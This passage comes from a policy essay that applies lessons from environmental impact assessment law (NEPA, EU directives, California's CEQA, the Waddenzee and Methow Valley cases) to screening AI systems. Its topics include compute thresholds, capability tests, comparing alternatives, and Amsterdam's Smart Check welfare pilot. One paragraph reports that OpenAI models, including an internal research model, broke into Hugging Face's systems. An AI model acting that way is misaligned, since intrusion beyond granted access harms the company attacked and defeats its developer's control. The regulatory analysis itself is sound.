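The Institute took the idea of scored answers from Canada, where federal departments must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put an automated decision system into use. The score places the system at one of four levels, from Level I (little or no impact) to Level IV (very high impact). The duties become stricter with each level, and at the top two a person must make the final decision. The questionnaire is the screening tool and, for many purposes, also the assessment.

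Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023), in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, examined a completed Canadian assessment of a program that evaluates employee reviews. They found apparently subjective yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes of the decision are very high, with no room to explain the answers. The section on training data covered only the general type of data, and the section on reducing harm mainly covered whether the department had documented processes for dealing with unexpected effects. They concluded that the exercise might be largely a rubber stamp.

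This is a serious problem for an assessment but a smaller one for screening. A crude questionnaire can be good enough to decide which systems need closer review, as long as that review follows. The European Law Institute's version includes such a review, at least for systems above the low-risk score.

Asking for written answers isn't a complete solution either. China requires companies to file short descriptions of certain algorithms. Mehta and colleagues cite a review of a partly disclosed filing on the "hot search" feature of Weibo, a Chinese social network. The reviewers found the filing so general that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed its contents.

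### Training compute

Lists and questionnaires both screen a system by its use, so they work poorly for general-purpose models. Lawmakers have therefore looked for a threshold based on a model's training.

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". The model then counts as posing "systemic risk", and its provider has extra duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations.

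*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) gives a much lower figure, 10²³ operations, as one sign that a model is general-purpose.

Training compute is attractive as a screening trigger for the same reason as a power station's heat output. The developer knows the approximate figure before training starts, because it has to plan for the chips and electricity, and an authority can check it without predicting what the model will be able to do. Training a frontier model also costs so much that a high threshold would not affect small companies and universities.

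The figure goes out of date quickly because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, if a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations to produce today, it would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two.

The compute needed to train a model with the dangerous ability would thus fall below California's threshold almost at once, and below the European one, which is ten times lower, after about 15 months. This estimate is an average and may not hold for every ability. But even if efficiency only tripled each year, the compute needed would fall below the European threshold in little more than two years.

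A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations has already started to go out of date, much as Ireland's 50-hectare limit for peat extraction did. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), the AI company Anthropic disclosed that it had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A screening law that relied only on this threshold would have missed some of the most capable models in the world. Anthropic added that public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high, so an authority relying on outside estimates might not have noticed that the models fell below the threshold.

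Lawmakers could lower the threshold every year to keep up. The European Commission has the power to change it, and its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes 10²⁵ as an initial figure. But if the threshold had to fall sixfold a year, it would drop in a little over two and a half years to 10²³, the figure that helps to identify an ordinary general-purpose model. The law would then cover many harmless models to catch a few efficient and dangerous ones, and the threshold would lose most of its convenience.

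### Testing what a model can do

A test of the model's abilities would be a more direct trigger. The law could require a full assessment of any model that can, for example, find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software, however much compute its developer used. Gains in efficiency would not make this threshold obsolete in the way they could a compute threshold.

The EU AI Act already relies on more than a compute threshold. The legal test in Article 51 is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, and training compute above 10²⁵ floating-point operations only creates a presumption that it does. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on criteria in Annex XIII. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the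 size and quality of the training data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles.

Mehta and colleagues describe an environmental precedent for a trigger based on test scores. The US Environmental Protection Agency inspects contaminated sites and scores them with its Hazard Ranking System. A site that scores above a uniform threshold can go on the national list for long-term clean-up. Mehta and colleagues compare this system with HELM, a set of tests that runs different language models on the same scenarios and measures qualities such as accuracy, bias and toxicity.

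Capability tests also have problems. A low score may only reflect too little effort by the testers, since a model can often do more with better instructions or extra software tools. Developers can train a model on material that resembles the test, which makes the score hard to interpret. Someone also has to decide which abilities matter and update the tests as models improve.

The biggest limitation of capability tests is that a developer can run them only after training at least part of the model, just as an inspector can score a contaminated site only after somebody has contaminated it. Compute is a poor guide to danger, but it is available before training. Since capability tests are a better guide, it therefore makes sense to use both and to choose when to apply each.

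### Five possible moments

A law could require screening at several points in the life of an AI system:

| Moment | What an authority could know | What a refusal would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before design | The purpose, the people affected, the alternatives | The whole project |
| Before training | Planned compute and data, the abilities of earlier models | Creation of the model |
| Before internal use | Test results for the trained model | Use inside the company |
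| Before release | More test results, experience from internal use | Sale or public access |
| Before a substantial modification takes effect | Records of real use | The new version or new use |

The European Law Institute's model rules require only that an assessment come before deployment. They set no specific date because the assessment should start early enough for the authority to make meaningful changes, but an authority that starts too early may not know what the system will look like. The comments on the rules recommend that the assessment accompany development.

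The one exception is for emergencies such as the Covid-19 pandemic. An authority can then deploy first and assess immediately afterwards if waiting would significantly harm the system's purpose and would be at least as risky as going ahead. The comments exclude general threats of crime or terrorism, which is wise, since a police department could otherwise claim a permanent emergency.

Screening before design works well for a tool with one purpose. A benefits office that wants to detect fraud can describe the purpose, the claimants and the current procedure before anyone writes code. But offices often buy existing software. If an office rejects a finished product, it prevents only its own use, and the provider can still sell the product to other offices, so a decision not to build has to bind the provider.

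#### Models that stay inside the company

A model can do harm before its public release, the stage at which screening seems most like a planning decision. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, according to OpenAI's technical report, the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model that the company used only internally. A check before release would have come too late to prevent that model's involvement.

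It is unclear how far the AI Act covers models that a company uses but doesn't release. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Andrš argues that the act may still cover some models that are never released, and that companies can't assume they are exempt. This matters more as companies use their models to help build the next ones, because they do that work almost entirely in-house.

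The European directive on environmental impact assessment exempts short-lived test projects from automatic assessment but keeps them subject to its screening rules. A similar rule for AI would let companies run ordinary experiments freely while requiring screening before they gave a powerful new model access to their own code, staff accounts or the internet.

#### Updates and new uses

The environmental directive sorts extensions into the same two lists as new projects. This works fairly well for a factory, because an extension usually needs visible building work.

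Copying the rule directly would work badly for AI. If a law required a new assessment whenever additional training exceeded 10²⁵ operations, it could miss small changes that have large effects. Someone with a copy of a model needs very little compute to remove much of the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. A developer can also connect a model to a bank account without changing the model.

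It can even be hard to say what has changed. Mehta and colleagues give the example of BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot that combined several models with automated safety filters and user feedback. They argue that describing any one part at one moment would reveal little about how the whole system behaves. A developer could change the chatbot's answers by replacing one filter, without touching the main model.

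The European Law Institute took its rule on repeat assessments from data protection law and the draft AI Act, apparently because it recognised that the environmental directive was little help. An authority must review a system when there are signs of substantial harm not foreseen in the original report. Changes to the software, the context or the staff who use it can prompt a review. Routine reviews take place after the first six months of use and then every two years. If the experts took part in the first assessment, they receive the amended report, but the authority does not have to consult the public again.

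A screening rule based on a system's context and staffing as well as its design is better than one based on design alone. A program meant to give social workers a second opinion no longer serves that purpose when budget cuts leave nobody with time to disagree with it, even though its code is the same.

A two-year interval looks too long for a frontier model, which may have had several successors by then. Mehta and colleagues propose that developers continuously record changes to the system and how it performs with real users. These records would give an authority better evidence, but the law would still have to specify which entries require a new decision.

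If each update only has to be minor compared with the previous version, a company can make fifty minor updates and end up with a very different system without another screening. This resembles project splitting, whether or not the company intends it. An AI law could add small changes together, as Ireland's forestry rule did with adjacent planting. It could compare each update with the last version an authority assessed, and require another screening once the difference was large enough.

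Putting an unchanged model to a new use also involves no visible activity, such as building work, that would alert anyone. The AI Act makes the company that introduces a high-risk purpose responsible for it, which is sensible when a bank adapts a general model for credit scoring. But the original developer may be the only one who can see that hundreds of banks have done the same, so the law would also need a way for developers to report patterns across their customers.

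### The last moment for "do not build"

An authority can still reject a single-purpose tool outright until the developer starts building it or a public body signs a contract to have it built. By then, the authority can know what the software is for, whom it will affect and what happens without it, which is most of what it needs to know.

The last opportunity to screen a frontier model before it exists is just before the main training run. After that, the model is a file. An authority can still forbid its sale and restrict its internal use, but thieves can copy the file, which isn't a risk with a dam. The developer will also have spent a great deal of money, and its managers and investors will want something in return.

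Screening before training would happen when the authority knows least about the model. It would be like screening a power station when the company can state the plant's size but not its fuel. If the authority refused every large training run on such evidence, it would block many useful models, but if it waited for proof of danger, it would never refuse a run before it started.

The law could require screening of a developer's next model before training, whatever its planned compute, if the previous one had reached a specified level in capability tests. This would have a better chance of catching efficient models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. It would miss developers with no previous model, so a compute threshold would still be useful for covering them.

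Screening before training would then decide whether the developer needed a full assessment before starting. A second check would test the model itself before internal use. If the model proved more dangerous than predicted, the authority could order the developer to keep it switched off or delete it. Deletion is the closest option to never having built the model, but it works only if no other copies exist.

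## Comparing alternatives, including not building the system

An authority can't sensibly refuse a project without some idea of what would happen instead. Environmental law therefore requires impact reports to cover alternatives. Suppose a town with a congested high street proposes a bypass through a wood. The report should state the purpose, which is to reduce traffic in the high street, and consider other reasonable ways to achieve it, such as a different route, a ban on lorries or better buses. It should then compare the effects of each option, including building nothing.

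For a proposed bypass through a wood, the no-action alternative is to build nothing. The environmental report has to describe the future the town would get without the bypass, not just the high street as it is today, because traffic might grow by a fifth over the next ten years, or fall when a new railway station opens. That future is also the baseline against which the authority measures the effects of the other options. If the report compared only three routes through the wood, one of them would come out best even if all three were worse than leaving the wood alone.

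### Three versions of the duty

In the United States, NEPA has required agencies to consider alternatives since 1970. As amended in 2023, it calls for a "reasonable range" of alternatives that are technically and economically feasible and meet the purpose of the proposal. The agency must also analyse any environmental harm from taking no action. It can still choose the most damaging option if it has studied the others properly.

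The European Union directive asks for less. The company must describe the reasonable alternatives that it studied, compare their environmental effects and give the main reasons for its choice. A company that never thought about a smaller power station has little to describe. The CJEU held in *Holohan* (2018) that a company must include the main alternatives it studied even if it rejected them early on, but that doesn't oblige it to think of new ones. The directive also requires an outline of how the environment would probably develop without the project, which does part of the job of a no-action alternative. (EU habitats law has a much stricter "no alternatives" test for projects that would damage certain protected sites.)

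California goes furthest of the three. Under the California Environmental Quality Act (1970), a state or local agency should not approve a project as proposed if a feasible alternative or mitigation measure would substantially reduce its significant harm. "Feasible" means achievable within a reasonable time, given economic, environmental, social and technological factors. The report must include a "no project" option. If that option does the least environmental damage, the report must also name the least damaging of the remaining options. This requirement is sensible because building nothing will often be the best option on environmental effects alone, and the agency still needs to know the next best choice.

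An agency in California can still approve a harmful project, but it must first find that the alternatives and measures that would avoid the harm are infeasible. It must then adopt a "statement of overriding considerations", which explains why benefits such as housing or jobs outweigh the remaining harm. In *City of Marina v. Board of Trustees* (2006), California State University wanted to expand a campus but had declined to help pay for road improvements and other works outside it. The state's Supreme Court held that the university could not rely on the benefits of the expansion to excuse harm that it could feasibly reduce.

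The Californian rule is a substantive test, since a proposal that fails it should not get approval, and it looks like the most useful version for a go/no-go stage. The agency only has to find a less harmful way of doing roughly the same thing, so lawmakers don't have to decide in advance how much harm is too much. Its weakness is that the agency also judges what is feasible and which benefits are large enough, and courts generally accept its judgement if substantial evidence supports it.

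### How a statement of purpose can remove the alternatives

All three versions depend on how someone describes the purpose. The best-known American example is *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey* (1991). Burlington Air Express, a cargo airline, wanted to move its hub from Fort Wayne, Indiana, to Toledo, Ohio, and Toledo needed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to approve an expansion of its airport. The FAA's impact statement examined only two options in detail, approving the expansion and doing nothing. People who lived near the airport sued, partly because the agency had not examined airports in other cities as closely.

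The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the FAA on this point. Judge Clarence Thomas wrote that an agency may not define its goal so narrowly that the review becomes a "foreordained formality". But he accepted the FAA's account of its goal, which was to help launch a new cargo hub in Toledo and so help the city's economy. An airport in Indiana could not meet that goal, however few people lived near it. Judge James Buckley dissented, objecting that the agency had taken the airline's word that only Toledo was suitable. The airline had looked at seventeen sites in four states before choosing Toledo.

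The majority's view has some merit, because the FAA could not order an airline to set up in another city, and a detailed study of seventeen airports would have taken years. But the ruling lets an applicant eliminate competing options by how it describes what it wants.

Applicants could exclude alternatives by defining a project's purpose narrowly, and this would be even easier with AI than in environmental review. If a benefits office states its purpose as "to introduce a machine-learning system for selecting claims to investigate", the only alternatives are other machine-learning systems. If the purpose is "to reduce wrong payments without troubling people who are entitled to benefits", the office could also hire staff or shorten the form. An AI law could require applicants to name the problem rather than the technology, and allow the authority to rewrite a purpose that only one product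 could serve.

### What an AI comparison would include

With the broader purpose, the office would have at least six options to compare:

| Option | What the office would do | What it would need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| No system | Caseworkers go on choosing claims to check | How often they are wrong, and about whom |
| More staff | Hire people to help claimants complete the form | How many errors this prevents for the money |
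| A simple rule | Check every claim with a missing payslip, plus a random sample | How many errors a model would catch that the rule misses |
| A narrower model | Look only for mismatches in declared income | Whether this covers most of the wrong payments |
| Advice | A model recommends and a caseworker decides | How often caseworkers overrule the model |
| Automatic decisions | A model selects claims by itself | Whether claimants can find and correct its mistakes |

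Having the system advise caseworkers may differ little from letting it decide claims automatically. If a caseworker has four minutes for each claim and accepts 98% of the recommendations, the decisions are close to automatic, and the office still pays the caseworker. The office can only find out whether this will happen by trying the option.

### What existing AI assessments ask

Most AI assessments cover alternatives too late or too narrowly. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2026; first published in 2019) proposed a "human impact statement" that companies would write voluntarily. A company would identify the groups its algorithm could affect, study how errors affect each one, and look for reasonable alternatives that discriminate less. It would consider each alternative in detail and explain which it preferred.

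The alternatives in Katyal's proposal are other versions of the algorithm that use different data or predict a different target. Katyal drew on Selbst's proposal for police software, which drew on the old NEPA regulation. That regulation required a no-action alternative, which Selbst kept but Katyal's list omits. A company could therefore complete the impact statement without asking whether it needed an algorithm.

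Katyal also wanted a "substantive, rather than procedural" commitment and took California as a model, quoting the state's promise of fair treatment for people of all races, cultures and incomes. California's rule on feasible alternatives would have been a better model because it specifies when an agency should reject a project.

Once the postponed high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act apply, Article 27 will require public bodies and some companies, such as banks that use AI for credit scoring, to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a high-risk system. Article 27 does not mention alternatives, but it requires them to describe how, how often and for how long they will use the system, whom it could affect, the risks to those people, the human oversight and what they will do if something goes wrong.

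Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, explains that the European Parliament secured this assessment in a compromise, after the European Commission's proposal had done too little to build fundamental rights into its risk rules. The act doesn't specify how to identify and measure the risks, so the article sets out the building blocks of a template that takes an organisation through planning and scoping, risk analysis, and measures to reduce the risks. An organisation could then conclude that the remaining risk is too high. But a process that begins with a proposed system and works to make it safer won't usually lead a bank, for example, to compare the system with an experienced loan officer.

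The Dutch government's template, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to offering a real choice. It revises a human rights assessment that Utrecht University developed for the Interior Ministry. A group of four to seven people, including a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer, works through it in about five hours of meetings, plus the lawyer's research. They start with the problem the algorithm is supposed to solve, and later state what the alternatives are and why this type of algorithm suits the goal best. If the effect on human rights looks unacceptable, they consider safeguards and alternatives and go through the process again.

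The group ends by advising whether to use the algorithm and on what conditions, and a senior official or politician can then approve the advice. Gerards and colleagues also ask the group to plan how to remove the algorithm if it turns out to be unwanted. This is close to a go/no-go stage, but the project's own staff give the advice, and the template doesn't require the official to follow it.

Some researchers have focused on whether to start building a system. Barocas, Biega and colleagues (2020) organised a conference session, *When not to design, build, or deploy*, which treated refusing to build a system as a legitimate result of fairness research but did not supply a procedure for deciding. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) offer one in *The Situate AI Guidebook*, a set of discussion questions for American public agencies, developed with agency leaders, AI developers, frontline workers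 and community advocates. The questions cover a proposed system's goals, its social and legal effects, the limits of the data, and whether the agency could manage it.

The guidebook's main advantage is that an agency would use it before anyone had written code or signed a contract. But it is voluntary, so an agency that has already made up its mind can skip it.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model is probably the best-documented test of these methods. The city gave its code and documents to reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*, who published their findings in June 2025. Most of this account comes from the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

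When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application looks suspicious enough to send to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from a city official. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over this decision from caseworkers.

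#### Purpose and cost

The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find errors in a larger share of them. Its entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, also lists the aims of sparing residents unnecessary checks, stopping people from running up debts through wrong payments and keeping welfare affordable. Much of this was a good statement of purpose, because staff or a simple rule could also have served these aims. But the entry compares the model only with the existing way of working.

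Smart Check used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and any earlier benefits, to produce a risk score. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can follow, and left out gender, nationality and age. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations.

City staff projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. The city later estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte, though it warned that its own staff's work was hard to count. On these figures, Smart Check would have paid for itself in under three months. But the projection compares the model only with changing nothing. If better-trained caseworkers could have saved €2 million a year, for example, the model would have saved only €400,000 a year more.

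#### The claimants' objections

In late 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 residents and interest-group representatives that included people on benefits. In March 2022 the council told the city to stop. It wrote that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, the members also objected to treating age as a sign of fraud and to the lack of democratic control.

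City staff responded by removing age and some other variables, then continued the project. The Participation Council had recommended the no-action alternative, but the staff treated its objections as design advice. The elected city council had even less influence. Its members heard about the pilot in March 2023, after years of work and in the same month the city had planned to start it.

The city completed a data protection assessment, an ethics guide and an earlier version of the Utrecht human rights assessment. Hans de Zwart, a former director of the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom who advised the city, told the reporters that the city had used every tool in the "responsible-AI tool kit" on something that was "fundamentally a bad idea".

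#### Tests before the pilot

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators checked the flagged cases again, with no consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be flagged by mistake as those with a Western one.

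The city chose this measure, the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. Another reasonable measure gives the opposite result. The model was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch applicants it flagged and 33.3% of the non-Dutch applicants it flagged. The choice of measure can therefore change which alternative comes out best, so the authority ought to choose the measure before it sees any results.

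The staff also tested their caseworkers for bias, which is rare, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The staff then reweighted the cases in the model's training data, and most of the gap between nationalities disappeared. In internal tests, the reweighted model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

#### The pilot

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model was supposed to reduce investigations, but it mostly increased them, and it was hardly any better than the old process at finding applications that warranted investigation. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

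Lighthouse Reports suggests that the extra investigations happened because the score needed to trigger one was probably too low. More than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city could have reduced the number of investigations by raising the threshold, but the new bias was harder to explain.

Accounts of the pilot disagree about whether the model did better than the old method. openresearch.amsterdam reports that it appeared to, with fewer people wrongly flagged, and that the test for bias was inconclusive. The Pulitzer Center article says the model was no better than a caseworker and that a human reviewed each application alongside it. Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the old sorting during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two directly.

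The Algorithm Register entry supports the last version, because it describes the model labeling each application before an investigator checks the flagged ones. If that's right, the city removed its own baseline when it most needed one. It could have had caseworkers sort the same applications without seeing the model's scores, then sent a random sample from both piles to investigators.

#### Why the city stopped

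In early November 2023 de Zwart recommended ending the project, partly because the city had not shown that it needed the model enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city couldn't be certain of preventing discrimination. The project team had wanted about another year to improve the model. The following April, the city council agreed with the alderman's decision.

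A politician rejected the model before the city had put it into permanent use. But he did so at his own discretion, and no rule would have stopped a less cautious politician from continuing.

Critics suggested other uses for the money. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, recalled discussing whether it could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, suggests in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that governments might do better to prevent fraud in the first place. Some of these ideas change the purpose as well as the method, so a review limited to "selecting applications for investigation" would have excluded them.

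A comparison on paper might not have stopped Smart Check. In internal tests in early 2023, the model was more accurate than caseworkers and treated nationalities more equally, so even the Californian rule could have allowed it. A duty to compare alternatives for AI would probably need to include a trial, with no consequences for the people in it, before the consent decision. The comparison could have helped more in 2019, when Smart Check was still a plan to be weighed against extra staff and random checks.

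### Are biased humans the right baseline?

When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found this troubling and described it as "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents.

A model should be compared with the human process it would replace. An authority that rejects a model for being biased, without checking what will be used instead, may leave people worse off. NEPA's wording helps here because it requires agencies to consider the harm from taking no action.

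Using a baseline to measure change does not make the baseline acceptable. If an old factory pollutes a river, a replacement that pollutes 10% less is an improvement, but the authority should still ask whether the company could afford a cleaner one. Similarly, a model that is slightly fairer than today's caseworkers should also be compared with better-supervised caseworkers. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said its members had always considered the existing process discriminatory, so they were not defending it.

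The city began considering this option only after it gave up the model. It wrote in a 2024 letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, that it could not prevent bias altogether because every person has some. A second employee already checked each decision on an application. To find out whether bias was affecting the work, the city now planned to add random checks to those based on suspicion, which it could have tried five years earlier without a model.

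Random checks would also make the comparison more reliable. The city trained and tested Smart Check using its own employees' judgements about which applications deserved investigation, and admitted that these judgements were open to interpretation. If employees were too suspicious of one group, the training data and the test could both contain the same mistake.

Error rates also don't show how mistakes are distributed or how hard they are to correct. Two caseworkers may make different mistakes, so an applicant has some chance of getting the more careful one, whereas a model repeats its mistake for everyone in the same position. Henk Kroon, who helps claimants at the Amsterdam Welfare Association, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls". A fair comparison would therefore include how long it takes to get a wrong decision corrected under each option.

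### When a product has no single purpose

Smart Check had a single purpose, but a firm that sells a general-purpose model can't name one for its product. Gerards and colleagues acknowledge that their assessment depends on a clear purpose, which is usually harder to establish for general-purpose AI. A public body that buys such a model also generally can't find out what data the supplier used or what biases the model has. The policy writer Dean Ball is among those who think impact assessments are a poor fit for such a flexible technology.

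This is a good reason not to make the developer assess every possible use. The developer decides whether to train or release this particular model, now and in this form. An authority can assess that decision without knowing every use, just as it can assess an airport without knowing why each passenger is flying. The hospital or bank that deploys the model can assess its own use, with its own staff and patients or customers as the baseline.

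The developer does have alternatives for that decision. It could keep selling its current model or train a smaller one. It could leave material about dangerous viruses out of the training data. It could also release the model to a few hundred selected customers first, or offer it only through its own servers so that nobody can copy it. These options carry different risks, and the developer can compare them without listing every use of the model.

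However, the problem in the Toledo case would soon return. If a developer states its purpose as "to build the world's most capable model", it rules out any smaller or later model, whereas "to give customers better help with programming and research" would leave several options open.

The no-action alternative is harder, because a developer can argue that refusing its model would achieve nothing when a competitor is about to release a similar one. The US Bureau of Land Management made a similar argument when it approved coal leases in Wyoming, assuming that if it refused, other mines would supply the same amount of coal and the effect on the climate would be the same. In *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017), a federal appeals court rejected this assumption because the agency had no evidence for it. Less coal on the market would normally raise prices, and some power companies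 would then switch to other fuels.

An AI authority could ask for the same kind of evidence. The developer would have to show which competitor was likely to release a comparable model, how soon, and with what safeguards. If the release was likely in about six months, the no-action alternative would delay such a model by six months, which might be long enough to repair software that it could attack. The argument that a competitor would release a comparable model anyway would be much weaker for domestic rivals if they needed consent from the same authority. It would still be a serious argument for foreign developers, and the authority would have to estimate how far behind they were.

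## When environmental law can refuse a project

NEPA and the EU's directive on environmental impact assessment impose only procedural duties, so neither can make an authority refuse a harmful project. When environmental law does force a refusal, the rule usually comes from a separate statute that protects something specific, such as a wetland or a threatened species. (California's rule on feasible alternatives is unusual because it is part of the assessment law itself.)

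In environmental law, these separate statutes come closest to a go/no-go stage. EU habitats law requires an authority to refuse a project if it has reasonable doubts about whether it will cause harm, and Australia's national law lets a minister reject a project within weeks, before a full assessment.

### The ski resort and the deer

The Supreme Court's remark that NEPA prohibits uninformed rather than unwise decisions comes from a dispute over a proposed ski resort. In 1978 Methow Recreation applied to build the resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The valley below was a winter range and migration route for the state's largest herd of migratory mule deer.

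The US Forest Service had to decide on the permit, so it prepared an impact statement comparing five levels of development, from none to a resort for 10,500 skiers at a time. The Forest Service estimated that the deer herd could shrink by 15%, mainly because a resort would attract building to the valley. The state's game department thought the loss could exceed 50% of a population of more than 30,000. The Forest Service included both views in the statement and suggested measures the county might take, such as zoning to keep houses off the deer's winter range. It then approved the second-largest option, for 8,200 skiers.

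Four organisations sued, and a federal appeals court agreed with them. It held that NEPA required the Forest Service to work out the protective measures before granting the permit. The court also held that the agency had to write a "worst case analysis" if it couldn't get good enough information about the deer.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both requirements in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). An impact statement must discuss protective measures in reasonable detail, but the agency doesn't have to adopt any of them. Once the Forest Service had studied the effects properly, NEPA would have allowed it to decide that the skiing was worth losing 15%, 50% or even 100% of the herd.

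The court reasoned partly that the county and the state controlled the land where most of the harm would happen, and that it would be odd if the Forest Service could do nothing until they had decided what to do. This is a fair point about the limits of a federal agency, but it meant that the permit could rely on measures nobody had promised to take. A licence for a general-purpose AI model would have the same weakness if it relied on precautions that hospitals and banks might adopt later.

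The ruling on worst cases also matters for AI, since many people worry about unlikely but disastrous outcomes. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality had dropped the worst-case requirement in 1986 because it thought the rule overemphasised highly speculative harms. Agencies instead had to summarise the credible scientific evidence, including evidence about remote but severe effects. That works fairly well for deer, which biologists have long studied. There is much less scientific literature on a new kind of AI model, so an AI law should probably state what a developer must do when there is little evidence to summarise.

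The Forest Service had not challenged some of the appeals court's other objections to the impact statement, so those stood, and the appeals court sent the case back to the trial court, according to its later order on Justia. The resort's opponents could still delay the project over defects in the statement, but not over the loss of the deer.

*Using AI in NEPA Review* (Saren, 2025) cites a 1983 Supreme Court ruling that NEPA requires agencies to consider environmental consequences but not to rank them above other concerns. The court took the same view in *Seven County v. Eagle County* (2025).

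In *Methow Valley* the court added that other statutes may restrict what an agency can do, and cited the Endangered Species Act. But the impact statement had concluded that the resort would not affect any endangered or threatened species. Mule deer were not listed, so the act did not protect them. A substantive test can stop a project, but usually only to protect things that lawmakers have named.

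### No approval while doubt remains

The EU's Habitats Directive of 1992 protects a network of listed sites called Natura 2000. If a project could significantly affect one of these sites, Article 6(3) allows an authority to approve it only after establishing that it will not damage the site's "integrity". The ordinary assessment directive does not make approval depend on the assessment's result.

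The leading case is the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of 7. 9. 2004 — Case C-127/02*, usually known as *Waddenzee*. The Dutch government had licensed a fishing cooperative to collect cockles by machine in the Wadden Sea, an area on the Dutch coast with special protection for its birds. Two conservation groups objected that the machines permanently damaged the seabed and deprived oystercatchers and eider ducks of food.

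The Dutch government had already closed some areas to cockle fishing, and in years when food was scarce it reserved enough cockles and mussels to cover 60% of the birds' average needs. Most of the studies it had consulted did not clearly show significant harm. Its policy gave nature the benefit of the doubt only if the best information left "obvious doubt" about whether the fishing was safe.

The court's answer amounts to a test with several steps.

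The court counted each annual licence as a separate project, because each required a new decision on whether and where the cooperative could fish. It rejected the Dutch government's argument that the fishing was not a new project because it had gone on for years without becoming more intensive. This is a useful precedent for software, because a licence that expires brings a system back to the authority even if nobody reports a change. The Irish farmers who gradually added sheep, by contrast, never had to apply for anything.

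The authority must require an assessment of a project unless objective information rules out a significant effect on the protected site. An effect is significant if it is likely to undermine the site's conservation objectives, such as maintaining a population of eider ducks. This test is easier to apply than the general test of significance in environmental assessment because officials don't have to weigh every kind of harm against every other.

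The directive prescribes no method for the assessment. The assessment must use the best scientific knowledge to identify everything about the project that could affect those objectives, including its combined effects with other projects.

The authority must refuse the project unless "no reasonable scientific doubt remains" that the site's integrity is safe.

Whether the cockle studies could support a licence depended on the burden of proof. Dutch policy allowed a licence to rest on studies that failed to demonstrate clear harm. The same studies would not be enough under the CJEU's test, because failing to find harm does not show that there is none. The court left the Dutch authorities to apply the test to the cockles.

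The directive does not define "integrity", so authorities must use some judgement. But a national court can check whether an authority has stayed within the limits of the test, even if the country has failed to write the test into its own law. In a later Dutch case, which InforMEA summarises, a court held that the minister should not have let companies introduce Irish mussels and oysters into the Oosterschelde, another protected area, since nobody had shown that this would have no significant effects.

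#### The exception

A project that fails the test can still go ahead under Article 6(4) if it meets three conditions. Suppose a city wants to build a flood barrier across a protected estuary but, according to the assessment, the barrier would destroy mudflats where birds feed.

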